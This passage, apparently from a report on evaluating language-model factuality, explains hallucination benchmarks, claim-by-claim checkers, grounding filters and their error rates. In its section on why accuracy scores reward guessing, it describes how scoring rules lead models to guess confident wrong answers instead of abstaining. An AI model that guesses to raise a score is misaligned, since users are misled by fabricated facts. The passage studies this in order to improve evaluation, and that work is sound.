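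The hallucination rate can also rise when a model improves. Suppose a model gets 79 of 100 questions right and 12 wrong, and abstains on 9. Its rate is 12 out of 21, or 57%. If it then correctly answers one of the questions it used to skip, the rate becomes 12 out of 20, or 60%, with no new mistakes. In Artificial Analysis's overall Intelligence Index, accuracy on AA-Omniscience has a weight of 10%, and 1 minus the hallucination rate has a weight of 5%. The extra correct answer would lower the model's combined points from these two measures from 10.04 to 10.00.

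The net score would rise from 67 to 68, as it should, but it can also rank a model that never answers above most others. A model that always abstained would score 0, which would have put it fourth out of 36 at launch. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this but point out that even the most cautious model attempted 42% of the questions. A developer setting a release gate could avoid the problem by setting a minimum for correct answers and a maximum for wrong answers out of all questions.

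A model's overall rank can also differ from its rank in a single subject. At launch Grok 4 Fast came 16th overall but 7th in science, engineering and mathematics. A law firm should therefore look at the law results, though it can't get reliable ones by running the public questions itself. Jackson and colleagues published only a tenth of the original questions, which they warn is too few to compare subjects.

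#### Problems with the questions and the grader

All the questions are in English, and many of the sources are American or British. The researchers warn that questions written by GPT-5 may favor OpenAI's models. Developers could also train on the published questions. When version 1.1 came out in October 2026, 86 models scored almost the same on the public questions as on the private ones, with an average difference of 0.2 points. This shows that the public questions were a fair sample, but it can't rule out later training on them, because they had only just been published.

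Even short answers can be hard to grade consistently. Under the original grader's instructions, "100.2 million" counts as correct where the reference is "100 million", but "28.1 million" gets only partial credit where the reference is 28 million. A height of 1.75 metres is accepted for a man who is 1.73 metres tall, but "1.5" is rejected as the name of software version 1.5.0. Partial credit and abstention add nothing to the net score, so giving a correct answer only partial credit lowers a model's score by one point, and marking it incorrect lowers the score by two.

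### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

In May 2025 researchers asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, a computer scientist at OpenAI, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use this example in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* to introduce their argument that training on text produces such errors and that the usual way of scoring models gives developers a reason not to remove them.

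#### How the errors arise

The first part compares writing with sorting. Imagine a classifier that has to tell valid statements from errors, in a collection that is half valid statements and half errors picked at random. Any language model can do this job if you count a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a high enough probability. Kalai and colleagues prove that

$$\text{err} \ \ge\ 2\,\text{err}_{\text{class}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

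Here $\text{err}$ is the share of the model's output that is wrong, and $\text{err}_{\text{class}}$ is the share of statements it sorts wrongly. $|V|$ and $|E|$ are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements. The last term, $\delta$, measures how poorly the model's probabilities match the training text, and ordinary training tends to keep it small. For birthdays, each person has 364 wrong dates and only one right one, so the middle term is small too. A model that sorted 10% of such statements wrongly would then produce errors at least about 20% of the time.

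Models have trouble telling correct birthdays from incorrect ones because birthdays follow no pattern. Knowing other people's birthdays doesn't help a model work out a stranger's, the way knowing similar words helps it spell a new one. The researchers estimate how many such facts a model lacks from those that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

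Kalai and colleagues point out that hallucination isn't inevitable, since a program with a database and a calculator could answer the questions they cover and say "I don't know" to everything else. Their result applies to base models whose probabilities match the training text, and later training can teach a model to abstain.

#### A penalty for wrong answers

The second part of the argument explains why later training hasn't solved the problem. If a correct answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, a guess can't lower the score and might raise it. Even a randomly guessed birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the researchers reviewed gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, might still score "I don't know" below a passable answer with false details. A developer who trains a model to do well on such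 tests will therefore tend to get a model that guesses.

Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold $t$ in the question and take away $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. A model whose answer has a probability $q$ of being right can then expect to score

$$q - (1 - q)\,\frac{t}{1 - t}$$

This is positive only if $q$ is greater than $t$, so a model should answer when its confidence is above the threshold and abstain otherwise. With $t = 0.75$, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The paper gives it as 2, which would actually correspond to a threshold of two-thirds.) A model that is 60% confident should do different things under different rules:

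| Scoring rule | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score for answering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| AA-Omniscience | 1 | 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 | Answer |
| Threshold of 0.75 | 3 | 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6 | Abstain |

Stating the threshold matters because a model needs it to choose sensibly between answering and abstaining. The instructions for AA-Omniscience favour abstaining over a wrong answer but don't give the size of the penalty. A model that abstained at 60% confidence would be following them reasonably but would score lower on average than if it had answered. Its score therefore depends partly on how cautiously it interprets the instructions.

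#### Objections and later evidence

It follows from simple arithmetic that accuracy-only scoring rewards guessing. It is much less certain that new scoring rules would make models more honest, and Kalai and colleagues don't report an experiment that tests this. A penalty for wrong answers also works only if a model's confidence tracks its chance of being right. The paper reprints OpenAI's finding that GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions was well calibrated before reinforcement learning (training that rewards preferred answers) but less so afterwards.

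Any threshold is also somewhat arbitrary. The right penalty depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do, which is greater in a pharmacy than in a pub quiz. Kalai and colleagues agree but argue that an arbitrary threshold is fair as long as it is given in the prompt. They also concede that sorting answers into correct, wrong and "I don't know" ignores the size of an error and leaves no place for useful but imprecise replies such as "some time in autumn".

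Another criticism, from *Innovation* (2026), is that an earlier version of the theory, by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, has no real notion of truth. Under that version, a model trained on Wikipedia would count as hallucinating whenever it wrote something that isn't in Wikipedia, even if it was true. The 2025 paper avoids part of this problem by separating valid statements from errors directly, but it assumes that the training text contains no errors. The researchers argue that training on real text, which does contain errors, should only make models produce more of them.

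AA-Omniscience has penalised wrong answers since November 2025, but Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 still guessed more than the models before them. This is consistent with Kalai and colleagues' prediction that a few special hallucination tests would have little influence while the main benchmarks rewarded guessing. But developers may also have decided that the extra correct answers were worth the extra wrong ones.

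The main benchmarks have changed only a little. Humanity's Last Exam, one of the ten that the researchers reviewed, has a 2026 successor called HLE-Diamond. Models are told to state their confidence in their answers, but Artificial Analysis ranks them by accuracy alone. The company penalizes false statements more heavily in Harvey LAB-AA, a benchmark of legal work, where a single material hallucination reduces the score for a task to zero. A model that admits it can't finish a task also scores zero.

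### What short questions miss

Wei and colleagues leave open whether models that do well on short questions also write accurate long answers. A biography written by a chatbot, for example, may contain fifty claims, and the chatbot has to select which ones to include.

Tests of memory can also underrate a product that searches the web. In the FACTS results, GPT-5 mini answered 16% of the Parametric questions correctly and 68% of the Search questions. The two sets of questions differ, so the gap doesn't measure the benefit of search exactly, but a developer who looked only at the Parametric score might reject a useful product. Kalai and colleagues point out that even with search, a test that counts only accuracy still rewards guessing when the model finds nothing useful.

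Most of these tests avoid facts that change. Cheng and colleagues removed Search questions whose answers were likely to change within five years. This keeps the answer key valid, but the test can't detect a chatbot that gives last year's tax rate or names a minister who has since resigned.

Questions with a single correct answer also tend to rest on true premises, but a user might ask a chatbot what year Marie Curie won her third Nobel Prize, when she won only two. A good answer would correct the mistake. A model that accepts false premises loses no points for doing so on a test that contains none.

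Comparing a chatbot's answer with a reference answer of a few words can't show whether a true answer is misleading. Suppose a customer asks whether a savings product is safe, and the chatbot replies that the product has paid interest every year for a decade. If the chatbot doesn't mention that the deposits are uninsured, the customer may wrongly conclude that the product is safe.

Test writers also remove ambiguity that real users leave in their questions. One draft question for AA-Omniscience asked which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law, which is how far a party is liable for distant consequences of breaking a contract. Several cases do, so the agent changed the question to ask for the 2020 case decided by the Privy Council, a court in London that hears appeals from some Commonwealth countries. A law student would probably type something like the first version, and the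 best reply might be to ask which country the student meant. That reply would count as an abstention on AA-Omniscience because it requests more context.

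## Checking long answers one claim at a time

A biography may give the right birth year but the wrong birthplace, so testers can't grade it against an answer key of a few words. Instead, they split a long answer into separate claims, check each one and calculate the share that are correct.

### A worked example

Suppose a chatbot writes this about an invented beekeeper: "Elsie Marlow was a Welsh beekeeper, born in Cardiff in 1921. She wrote *The Patient Hive*, which came out in 1958 and won a national prize."

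The grader, usually a language model, first splits the text into claims that each contain one piece of information. It then rewrites each claim to make sense on its own, for example by replacing "she" with "Elsie Marlow", because a search for "She wrote a book" would find nothing useful. Finally, it looks for evidence and labels each claim. Suppose it finds an encyclopedia entry that gives Marlow's birthplace as Swansea and doesn't mention a prize.

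| Claim | Encyclopedia entry | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Elsie Marlow was Welsh | Agrees | Supported |
| Elsie Marlow was a beekeeper | Agrees | Supported |
| Elsie Marlow was born in Cardiff | Gives Swansea | Not supported |
| Elsie Marlow was born in 1921 | Agrees | Supported |
| Elsie Marlow wrote *The Patient Hive* | Agrees | Supported |
| *The Patient Hive* came out in 1958 | Agrees | Supported |
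| *The Patient Hive* won a national prize | Doesn't mention one | Not supported |

The answer scores five out of seven, or 71%. A grader that marked whole sentences would have given it zero, because each sentence contains an unsupported claim. An unsupported claim isn't always false. The entry contradicts the birthplace, but it doesn't mention the prize, which may be real.

### FActScore

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, turned this procedure into a benchmark. If $A_y$ is the list of claims in answer $y$, and $C$ is the knowledge source, the answer's score is

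$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|}\sum_{a \in A_y} \mathbf{1}[a \text{ is supported by } C]$$

A model's FActScore is the average over all its answers, excluding prompts it declined to answer. The researchers asked 2022 or 2023 versions of three products for biographies of 183 people and paid freelancers to check the claims against Wikipedia. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, 71.5%. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure, and all three products made more mistakes towards the end of an answer.

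PerplexityAI's score seems low for a product that could have copied from Wikipedia. Part of the reason is that irrelevant claims count as failures, and PerplexityAI often copied search results that had little to do with the person. Leaving out the irrelevant claims would raise its score to about 85%. A developer would need to know this because irrelevant claims and false claims need different fixes.

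FActScore measures only precision, the share of claims that are supported, so a model can raise its precision by writing less. When Min and colleagues used an automatic grader to compare more models, GPT-4 and ChatGPT had similar precision, but GPT-4 made 61 claims per biography and ChatGPT made 37. The score does not reflect the extra information in GPT-4's biographies.

### LongFact, SAFE and F1@K

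Google DeepMind researchers tried to give credit for length with LongFact, a set of questions released in 2024. A language model wrote the questions, which ask for detailed answers about broad concepts or particular things, such as a person or place. The grader, SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), searches Google instead of relying on Wikipedia.

In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) describe how SAFE works. A language model splits an answer into claims that make sense on their own. It then writes a search query for one claim, reads the short extracts that Google returns, and uses them to write the next query. After five searches, it decides whether the results support the claim.

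The score, F1@K, combines precision with a measure of how much the answer covers. Let $S$ be the number of supported claims in an answer and $N$ the number of unsupported ones. Recall normally means the share of all the relevant facts that an answer includes, but nobody can list every fact about a person or place. The tester instead chooses a number $K$ of supported claims that would be enough:

$$P = \frac{S}{S+N} \qquad R_K = \min\left(\frac{S}{K},\,1\right) \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2PR_K}{P+R_K}$$

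If an answer has no supported claims, its score is zero. Here are two answers with $K$ set to 64:

| | Supported claims | Precision | Recall up to 64 | F1@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 18 of 20 | 0.90 | 0.28 | 0.43 |
| Long answer | 64 of 80 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.89 |

The long answer scores twice as high, although it contains 16 unsupported claims and the short one only two. Someone collecting research leads might agree with that ranking, but a patient reading about a medicine probably wouldn't. The ranking depends on $K$. With $K$ set to 20, the short answer scores 0.90 and the long one still scores 0.89.

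When an answer has fewer than $K$ supported claims, the measure rewards guessing in the same way as SimpleQA's F-score. The short answer could score higher by adding any claim with a better than 21% chance of being supported (half its current score). Adding 20 claims, only five of them supported, would raise its score from 0.43 to 0.44. Recall up to $K$ also counts trivial claims if they are supported, so an answer can reach the target without including what the reader most needs to know.

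### Errors per claim and errors per answer

A low error rate per claim can still leave an error in many answers. If each claim has a 1% chance of being wrong and errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in 20 claims is $1 - 0.99^{20}$, or about 18%. In 60 claims, it is about 45%.

Factual errors often come in clusters, as toxic continuations do. A chatbot that confuses two people with the same name may get a whole biography wrong and make no mistakes in the next ten biographies. Testers therefore have to measure both the share of claims that are wrong and the share of answers that contain an error.

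OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety document published with that model in April, shows that accuracy per claim can improve much more than accuracy per answer. On conversations in which users had reported factual errors, GPT-5.5's claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but its answers were only 3% less likely to contain an error. (A literal 23% increase is possible only if at most 81% of GPT-5.4's claims were correct, so OpenAI may have meant 23% fewer errors.) OpenAI attributes the difference to GPT-5.5 making more claims per answer.

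That is probably only part of the explanation. Suppose the error rate per claim fell by 23%, from 10% to 7.7%, and answers still contained 20 claims. If errors were independent, the share of answers containing a mistake would fall by 9%, from 88% to 80%, because most long answers would still contain at least one mistake. If the number of claims also rose to 24, the share would fall only to 85%, a reduction close to the 3% that OpenAI reported.

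A release gate based on errors per answer thus favours models that write less, and F1@K has the opposite bias. Reporting the number of claims alongside both error rates would make it easier to see whether a model that passed tends to write less or more.

### How OpenAI measures hallucination

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (May 2026) describes three sets of prompts. The first represents real ChatGPT conversations in which facts matter a lot. The second consists of conversations, with identifying details removed, that users flagged because an earlier model had made a factual error. The third contains difficult medical, legal and financial questions. A language model with web access checks the answers for factual errors, and OpenAI calculates the share of claims that are wrong and the share of answers with at least one error.

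In August, OpenAI used the same three sets for two models that replaced GPT-5.5 Instant, as OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) describes. The table combines those results with figures from the earlier model's launch post, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant* (2026).

| Model | Compared with | Prompts | Reduction in errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Instant | GPT-5.3 Instant | High-stakes | 52.5% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | GPT-5.3 Instant | Flagged by users | 37.3% |
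| GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.5 Instant | All three sets | About 60% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.5 Instant | High-stakes | Over 60% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.5 Instant | The other two sets | About 30% |

These reductions are relative, so a 60% cut could take the error rate from 30% to 12% or from 3% to 1.2%. A release gate with a fixed limit might pass one of those models and fail the other.

OpenAI warns that the error rates in these tests don't show how often ChatGPT is wrong in ordinary use, because it chose difficult prompts. Users can report only the errors they notice, so the flagged conversations probably contain few convincing mistakes. These conversations were also selected for older models' failures, so a new model can look better simply by making its mistakes on other prompts.

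OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports hallucination results only for flagged conversations. It measures how often the model makes any factual error and how often it repeats the error the user reported. Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on both measures. The second is useful for checking that a known error is gone, but a model could pass it by replacing one false date with another.

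OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives figures for an older model in more typical use, tested on prompts representative of ChatGPT conversations with web browsing on. The chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* shows that GPT-5's reasoning version got 4.5% of its claims wrong, compared with 12.7% for its predecessor, o3. At least one major error appeared in 4.8% of GPT-5's answers and 22% of o3's. GPT-5's error rates per answer and per claim are so close partly because the rate per answer leaves out minor errors.

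OpenAI also tested GPT-5 on prompts from LongFact and FActScore, with o3 as the grader. o3 listed the relevant claims in each answer, then checked them on the web in batches of ten and marked each one true, false or unsure. It had the whole answer available while checking, which should help when a claim depends on an earlier sentence. Since o3 also graded its own answers, any bias in their favour would have made GPT-5's lead over o3 look smaller.

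Published rates can also be unstable. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) compares archived copies of Astra's launch post. Astra's hallucination rate was 4.2% in the first version, 2% a few hours later, and 4.2% again by the next day. The rate for GPT-5.6 Sol went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points with the exact model version and test run. A release gate that allowed at most 3% would have failed Astra on the first figure and passed it on the second. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, complained that the system card doesn't give the number of test items.

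### HalluHard: conversations with citations

HalluHard, a benchmark that Fan and colleagues introduced in February 2026, tests whether models can support detailed claims over several rounds of conversation. It has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on law, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. After each of the tested model's first two answers, another language model writes a natural follow-up question, so each conversation has three answers. The tested model must cite sources for its factual claims.

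Outside programming, the grader takes up to five claims from each answer and opens the cited sources, including PDFs. A claim counts as a hallucination, even if it is true, when the reference is wrong or the source doesn't support what the model wrote. For programming, the grader reads the whole answer and fails it if the code installs, imports or calls something that doesn't exist.

| Subject | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking with web search |
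|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medicine | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

The average is hard to interpret because it mixes errors per claim in three subjects with errors per answer in programming. Without programming, the web-search versions average 31% for Opus and 46% for GPT-5.2, a much wider gap than in the last row. Both models date from 2025, and their developers have since released stronger ones.

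Web search fixed references more reliably than it fixed content. On the research questions, GPT-5.2 gave a wrong reference for 28.1% of claims without search and 6.4% with it. Even with search, 51.6% of the model's claims weren't supported by the source it cited. Fan and colleagues suggest that the models often couldn't open the PDFs and so cited papers without reading the details.

Outside programming, hallucination rates rose in later answers. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer reappeared in later answers, probably because the model relied on its own earlier text. In programming, the rate fell as the conversations moved from building something to fixing a small part of it. A test of single answers would miss both changes.

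Fan and colleagues argue that checking a fixed number of claims keeps models from scoring higher by writing short, uninformative answers. This seems wrong, because a random sample of five claims has the same expected error rate as the whole answer. A model that makes only safe claims would still score higher.

They also report that GPT-5 models have reduced the hallucination rate on LongFact to about 1% without web search. HalluHard's rate is higher, at 30%, largely because its questions cover details that few web pages contain, while LongFact's cover well-documented subjects, and because HalluHard also requires a correct source.

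### When the checker is wrong

The grader can make errors when it splits the text. From "A rival claimed that Marlow stole the design", it might extract "Marlow stole the design", which the answer never asserted. The score also depends on how finely the grader splits the text. If it had kept "born in Cardiff in 1921" as one claim, the biography above would have scored four out of six, or 67%, instead of 71%. If an answer invents a prize and then describes the ceremony, the judges and the money, the grader counts a single mistake as four or more false claims.

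Search results cause other errors. SAFE reads only the extracts the search service returns, so it can reject a true claim when the evidence is in a table further down the page. It can also accept a false claim when an extract is ambiguous. HalluHard's grader avoids some of this by reading full documents and searching again if the evidence is too thin.

*OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of FActScore, lists the original's three assumptions: nobody can dispute whether the source supports a claim, all claims matter equally, and the source never contradicts itself. These assumptions do not always hold. When Min and colleagues examined 30 of PerplexityAI's claims that annotators had marked as unsupported, they found that ten were not clear factual errors: five were matters of opinion, three were annotators' mistakes, one was irrelevant, and one concerned a film on which Wikipedia contradicted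 itself. Equal weighting also suits high-stakes answers poorly, because a wrong dose lowers the score no more than a wrong publication year.

Researchers have measured how often graders and people agree on individual claims:

| Test | Who was compared | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| FActScore | Two people | 88% to 96% |
| HalluHard, content of claims | Two people | 92.5% |
| HalluHard, content of claims | HalluHard's grader and people | 87.9% |
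| HalluHard, content of claims | OpenAI model with web search and people | 84.9% |
| HalluHard, content of claims | SAFE and people | 81.8% |
| GPT-5 system card | OpenAI's grader and people | 75% |

The HalluHard comparison used only about 120 claims from ten answers about research papers, so the gap between its grader and SAFE is about seven claims. OpenAI inspected the disagreements in its own check and concluded that its grader tended to find more real errors than the people did. That is plausible, since people get tired when they check dozens of claims, but the evidence would be stronger if the disagreements had been inspected by people who didn't know which verdicts came from the grader.

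Even with 88% agreement, a grader's false alarms can make models look more alike than they are, as with AILuminate's graders. If a grader mislabels 12% of true claims and 12% of false ones, two models that get 5% and 10% of their claims wrong will have measured error rates of 15.8% and 19.6%. OpenAI's grader disagreed with people on 25% of claims in the validation check, more than five times the 4.5% error rate it found for GPT-5. The ranking of GPT-5 above o3 is therefore more trustworthy than the exact 4.5% figure.

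An automatic grader can also get the overall score nearly right while misjudging individual claims, because false alarms and missed errors can cancel out. Min and colleagues report that their best automatic graders came within two percentage points of the human FActScore, but labelling InstructGPT's claims by tossing a coin would have missed its score by only 7.5 points. How well the errors cancel out also depends on the model being tested. One grader was within 0.4 points for ChatGPT but almost 10 points too low for PerplexityAI.

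Even a perfect grader would miss what the claims imply together. Suppose an answer states that Marlow ran a charity, that its money disappeared in 1970, and that she bought a villa that year. All three claims could be true even if she paid for the villa with an inheritance, but most readers would suspect theft. The grader doesn't check that accusation because no sentence states it. Omissions are just as hard to detect. Min and colleagues give the example of a biography of Mary I of England that explains how she lost her place in the line of succession but not how she regained it. Every statement in it can be correct even though it leaves out how she became queen.

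## Requiring answers to rest on supplied sources

Checking a claim against the whole web is slow, and the checker may not find the right page. A company whose chatbot answers questions about the company's products can narrow the search by supplying the relevant documents and requiring every answer to rest on them. It can apply this grounding requirement in a release test and to each live answer.

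### From question to checked answer

Suppose a customer asks a shop's chatbot about returning a television. The software searches the shop's documents and retrieves a passage: "Customers with a receipt may return televisions within 21 days." It adds the passage to the model's prompt with an instruction to use nothing else. Developers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. *CITECHOICE* (2026), a study of how search products credit their sources, gave the model a typical instruction to answer only from the supplied sources and, if they were insufficient, to "say what is missing instead of guessing".

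The shop's model writes, "You can return your television within 21 days if you have the receipt. We will refund you within a week," and cites the passage after each sentence. Many shops do promise a refund within a week, and the model may still draw on what it learned in training despite the instruction. So the software also tests whether the passage entails each sentence, meaning that the sentence must be true if the passage is. The sentence about the receipt passes, but the one about the refund fails because the passage doesn't mention refund times.

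The product can now show the answer with a warning, delete or rewrite the unsupported sentence, or withhold the whole answer. Deleting works well here because the rest of the answer makes sense on its own. But if the checker had wrongly flagged a sentence such as "You can't return a set that you have repaired yourself", deleting it would have made the answer misleading.

### Entailment checkers

A general-purpose language model can do the entailment test, but a product that checks every sentence of every answer needs something cheaper. *MiniCheck* (2024) presents a small model, with 770 million parameters, that reads a document and a sentence and returns a score between 0 and 1. A score above 0.5 counts as supported. If there are several documents, the software checks the sentence against each one separately and keeps the highest score. With $M(D_j, c)$ as the score for sentence $c$ and document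 $D_j$, and $t$ as the threshold, the rule is

$$c \text{ is supported if } \max_j M(D_j, c) > t$$

Such a checker has to detect small mismatches. In one of the paper's examples, a travel expert says in an interview that he understands delays due to weather but that labour problems are within the airlines' control. A summary states that airlines blame weather and labour problems and that experts disagree. The claim of disagreement is unsupported because the expert disagreed only about labour.

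To teach the checker to catch such errors, the researchers had GPT-4 write much of the training data. GPT-3.5 broke a claim into facts, and for each fact GPT-4 wrote two sentences that supported it only in combination. GPT-4 then wrote one document containing all the sentences and another with one left out. The documents look alike, but only the complete one supports the claim. The researchers combined 14,000 examples made by this method and a similar one with 21,000 from an existing collection.

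They tested the checker on ten sets of sentences that people had labelled. Their measure, balanced accuracy, gives equal weight to supported and unsupported sentences:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{supported sentences accepted}}{\text{all supported sentences}} + \frac{\text{unsupported sentences flagged}}{\text{all unsupported sentences}}\right)$$

*MiniCheck* reports scores of 74.7% for its best model and 75.3% for GPT-4 as it was in early 2024, where random guessing would score 50%. Checking all 13,000 sentences cost $0.24 with the small *MiniCheck* model and $107 with GPT-4. But both models scored only about 59% on answers to questions written by experts.

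Splitting sentences into single facts before checking them, as FActScore does, made little difference. It raised GPT-4's score by 0.3 points and lowered the small model's by 1.4. Splitting still helps locate errors, because the small model gives no reasons and a verdict on a whole sentence doesn't show which part failed. The researchers trained the checker only on English.

Vectara, which sells search and question-answering software, has a similar model called HHEM. It also scores text from 0 to 1, and anything below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer grounding checks to companies that build products on their cloud services. In Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails, for example, the customer sets a minimum grounding score, and the filter blocks answers that score lower.

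### Choosing the threshold

Suppose a chatbot writes 1,000 sentences, of which 40 are unsupported, and a checker catches 90% of the unsupported sentences but wrongly flags 5% of the others. The checker finds 36 unsupported sentences, misses 4 and raises 48 false alarms. More than half of its flags are wrong, despite its low error rates, because supported sentences are far more common than unsupported ones.

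With a higher threshold, a sentence needs a higher score to pass, so the checker catches more unsupported sentences but also raises more false alarms. The other two rows in this table show what might happen to the same 1,000 sentences at a lower and a higher threshold.

| Threshold | Caught | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (catches 70%, wrongly flags 1%) | 28 | 12 | about 10 |
| Middle (catches 90%, wrongly flags 5%) | 36 | 4 | 48 |
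| High (catches 97.5%, wrongly flags 15%) | 39 | 1 | 144 |

The best threshold depends on what the product does with a flagged sentence. If it deletes the sentence, the middle threshold leaves 916 sentences, 4 of them unsupported. This cuts the share of unsupported sentences from 4% to 0.4% but also removes 48 supported ones. A product that instead withholds any answer containing a flagged sentence loses much more good text. It would withhold 40% of fully supported ten-sentence answers ($1 - 0.95^{10}$, if the errors are independent). A company that wants to withhold answers could first have a slower, more accurate model review the flagged sentences.

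The checker in this example is also more accurate than those researchers have measured, with a balanced accuracy of 92.5%. MiniCheck's best model has a balanced accuracy of about 75%. A checker that caught 75% of unsupported sentences and wrongly flagged 25% of the rest would match that, and it would find 30, miss 10 and raise 240 false alarms. The MiniCheck model's scores ranged from 59% to 86% across the ten sets, so results on a particular company's documents could be better or worse.

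Adjusting the threshold may not help much either. *MiniCheck* notes that most checkers return scores close to 0 or 1, so small changes have little effect. A company should therefore have people label a sample of its own chatbot's sentences and count the errors at several thresholds before choosing one.

### FACTS Grounding

A release test can use slower graders than a live filter. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced the benchmark that later became the grounding part of Google's FACTS suite. It has 1,719 prompts, half of them private. Each contains a document, a request written by a person, and an instruction to use only the document. The documents average 2,500 tokens and run up to 32,000. The requests call for summaries, rewritten text or answers to questions, and none should need mathematics or expert knowledge.

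The graders, which are large language models, first check that the answer addresses the request. Without this step, a model could score well by being vague. If asked why a company's revenue fell in the third quarter, it could reply that the company had faced challenges affecting its revenue. A financial report would support that reply, but the reply doesn't explain the fall. In the original version, an answer failed this check only if all three graders rejected it. Counting such answers as failures lowered the models' scores by 1% to 5%.

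The graders then look for claims that the document doesn't support, and a single unsupported claim fails the whole answer. A model's score is the share of its answers that pass, averaged over the graders. Jacovi and colleagues used graders from three developers because they found that models rated their own answers about 3% higher than other models' answers.

The version released in December 2025 has the same prompts but only two graders, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. Cheng and colleagues compared them with human ratings of 320 answers. Their percentages correspond to these counts:

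| Grader | Grounded answers wrongly rejected | Ungrounded answers wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 42 of 252 | 35 of 68 |
| GPT-5 | 69 of 252 | 22 of 68 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with the human ratings on 76% of the answers and GPT-5 on 72%. A grader that accepted every answer would have agreed on 79% but would be useless for comparing models. The researchers chose Gemini and GPT-5 because they did best on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising grounded and ungrounded answers.

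At these error rates, a model whose answers were all grounded would score about 78, and a model with no grounded answers would score about 42. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best score in December 2025, 74.2, which is close to 78. But o3 scored 36.2, which is below 42, so either the graders' error rates vary from model to model or many of o3's answers failed the check on the request. The scores are therefore more useful for ranking models than for estimating how many of their answers are grounded.

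### Why rankings differ between tests

Vectara's leaderboard tests only summarisation. Each model summarises a set of articles, HHEM scores the summaries, and the hallucination rate is the share that score below 0.5. AI CERTS's *Generative AI Hallucination Tracker Reaches New Milestone* describes a newer set of about 7,700 longer articles on law, medicine and finance. On this set, Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 13.6%, while the much smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite had the lowest, at 3.3%. In a May 2026 snapshot reported by CodingFleet, the rates were 12.0% for Claude Opus 4.7, 10.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 9.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Haiku is the smallest of the Claude models, so larger models did not always summarise more faithfully.

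Gemini 3 Pro came first in the FACTS suite overall because of its results on the questions that tested memory and search. It answered 76% of the memory questions correctly, compared with 31% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. On Grounding, however, it scored 69.0, about the same as Gemini 2.5 Flash (69.9) and lower than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Knowing more helps a model on a memory test but can hurt it on a grounding test. If an article about a bridge doesn't mention when it opened and a model adds the right year to its summary, many readers would welcome the addition, but the article doesn't support it. Such additions probably explain part of the difference, although the published scores don't show which claims failed. Answer length may matter too, because FACTS Grounding counts errors per answer and so favours models that write less.

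The two grounding tests also use different checkers, which make different mistakes. In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, Tamber, Bao and colleagues describe Vectara's work on the leaderboard and acknowledge limitations in current hallucination detection. A company choosing a model to answer from its documents should therefore also test the best few models on those documents.

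### How well news answers are sourced

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the EBU, an alliance of public broadcasters, is the largest human check of sourcing in finished products. Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity the same 30 news questions. They based the questions on what their audiences search for and didn't try to trick the assistants. Each prompt asked the assistant to use the broadcaster's own material where possible.

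271 journalists rated 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written them. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, appearing in 31% of answers. These included claims that the cited page didn't support, answers with no sources, and false statements about where information came from.

Gemini accounted for most of the sourcing problems. Without it, the figure falls to 18%.

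| Assistant | Significant sourcing problem | Significant inaccuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 72% | 14% |
| ChatGPT | 24% | 20% |
| Copilot | 15% | 18% |
| Perplexity | 15% | 16% |

The inaccuracy column leaves out misquotation, which the journalists rated separately. Gemini had the worst sourcing but the fewest serious inaccuracies, so a test of factuality alone would have ranked it first. Readers would often have had nothing to check its answers against, because 42% contained no link to a specific page.

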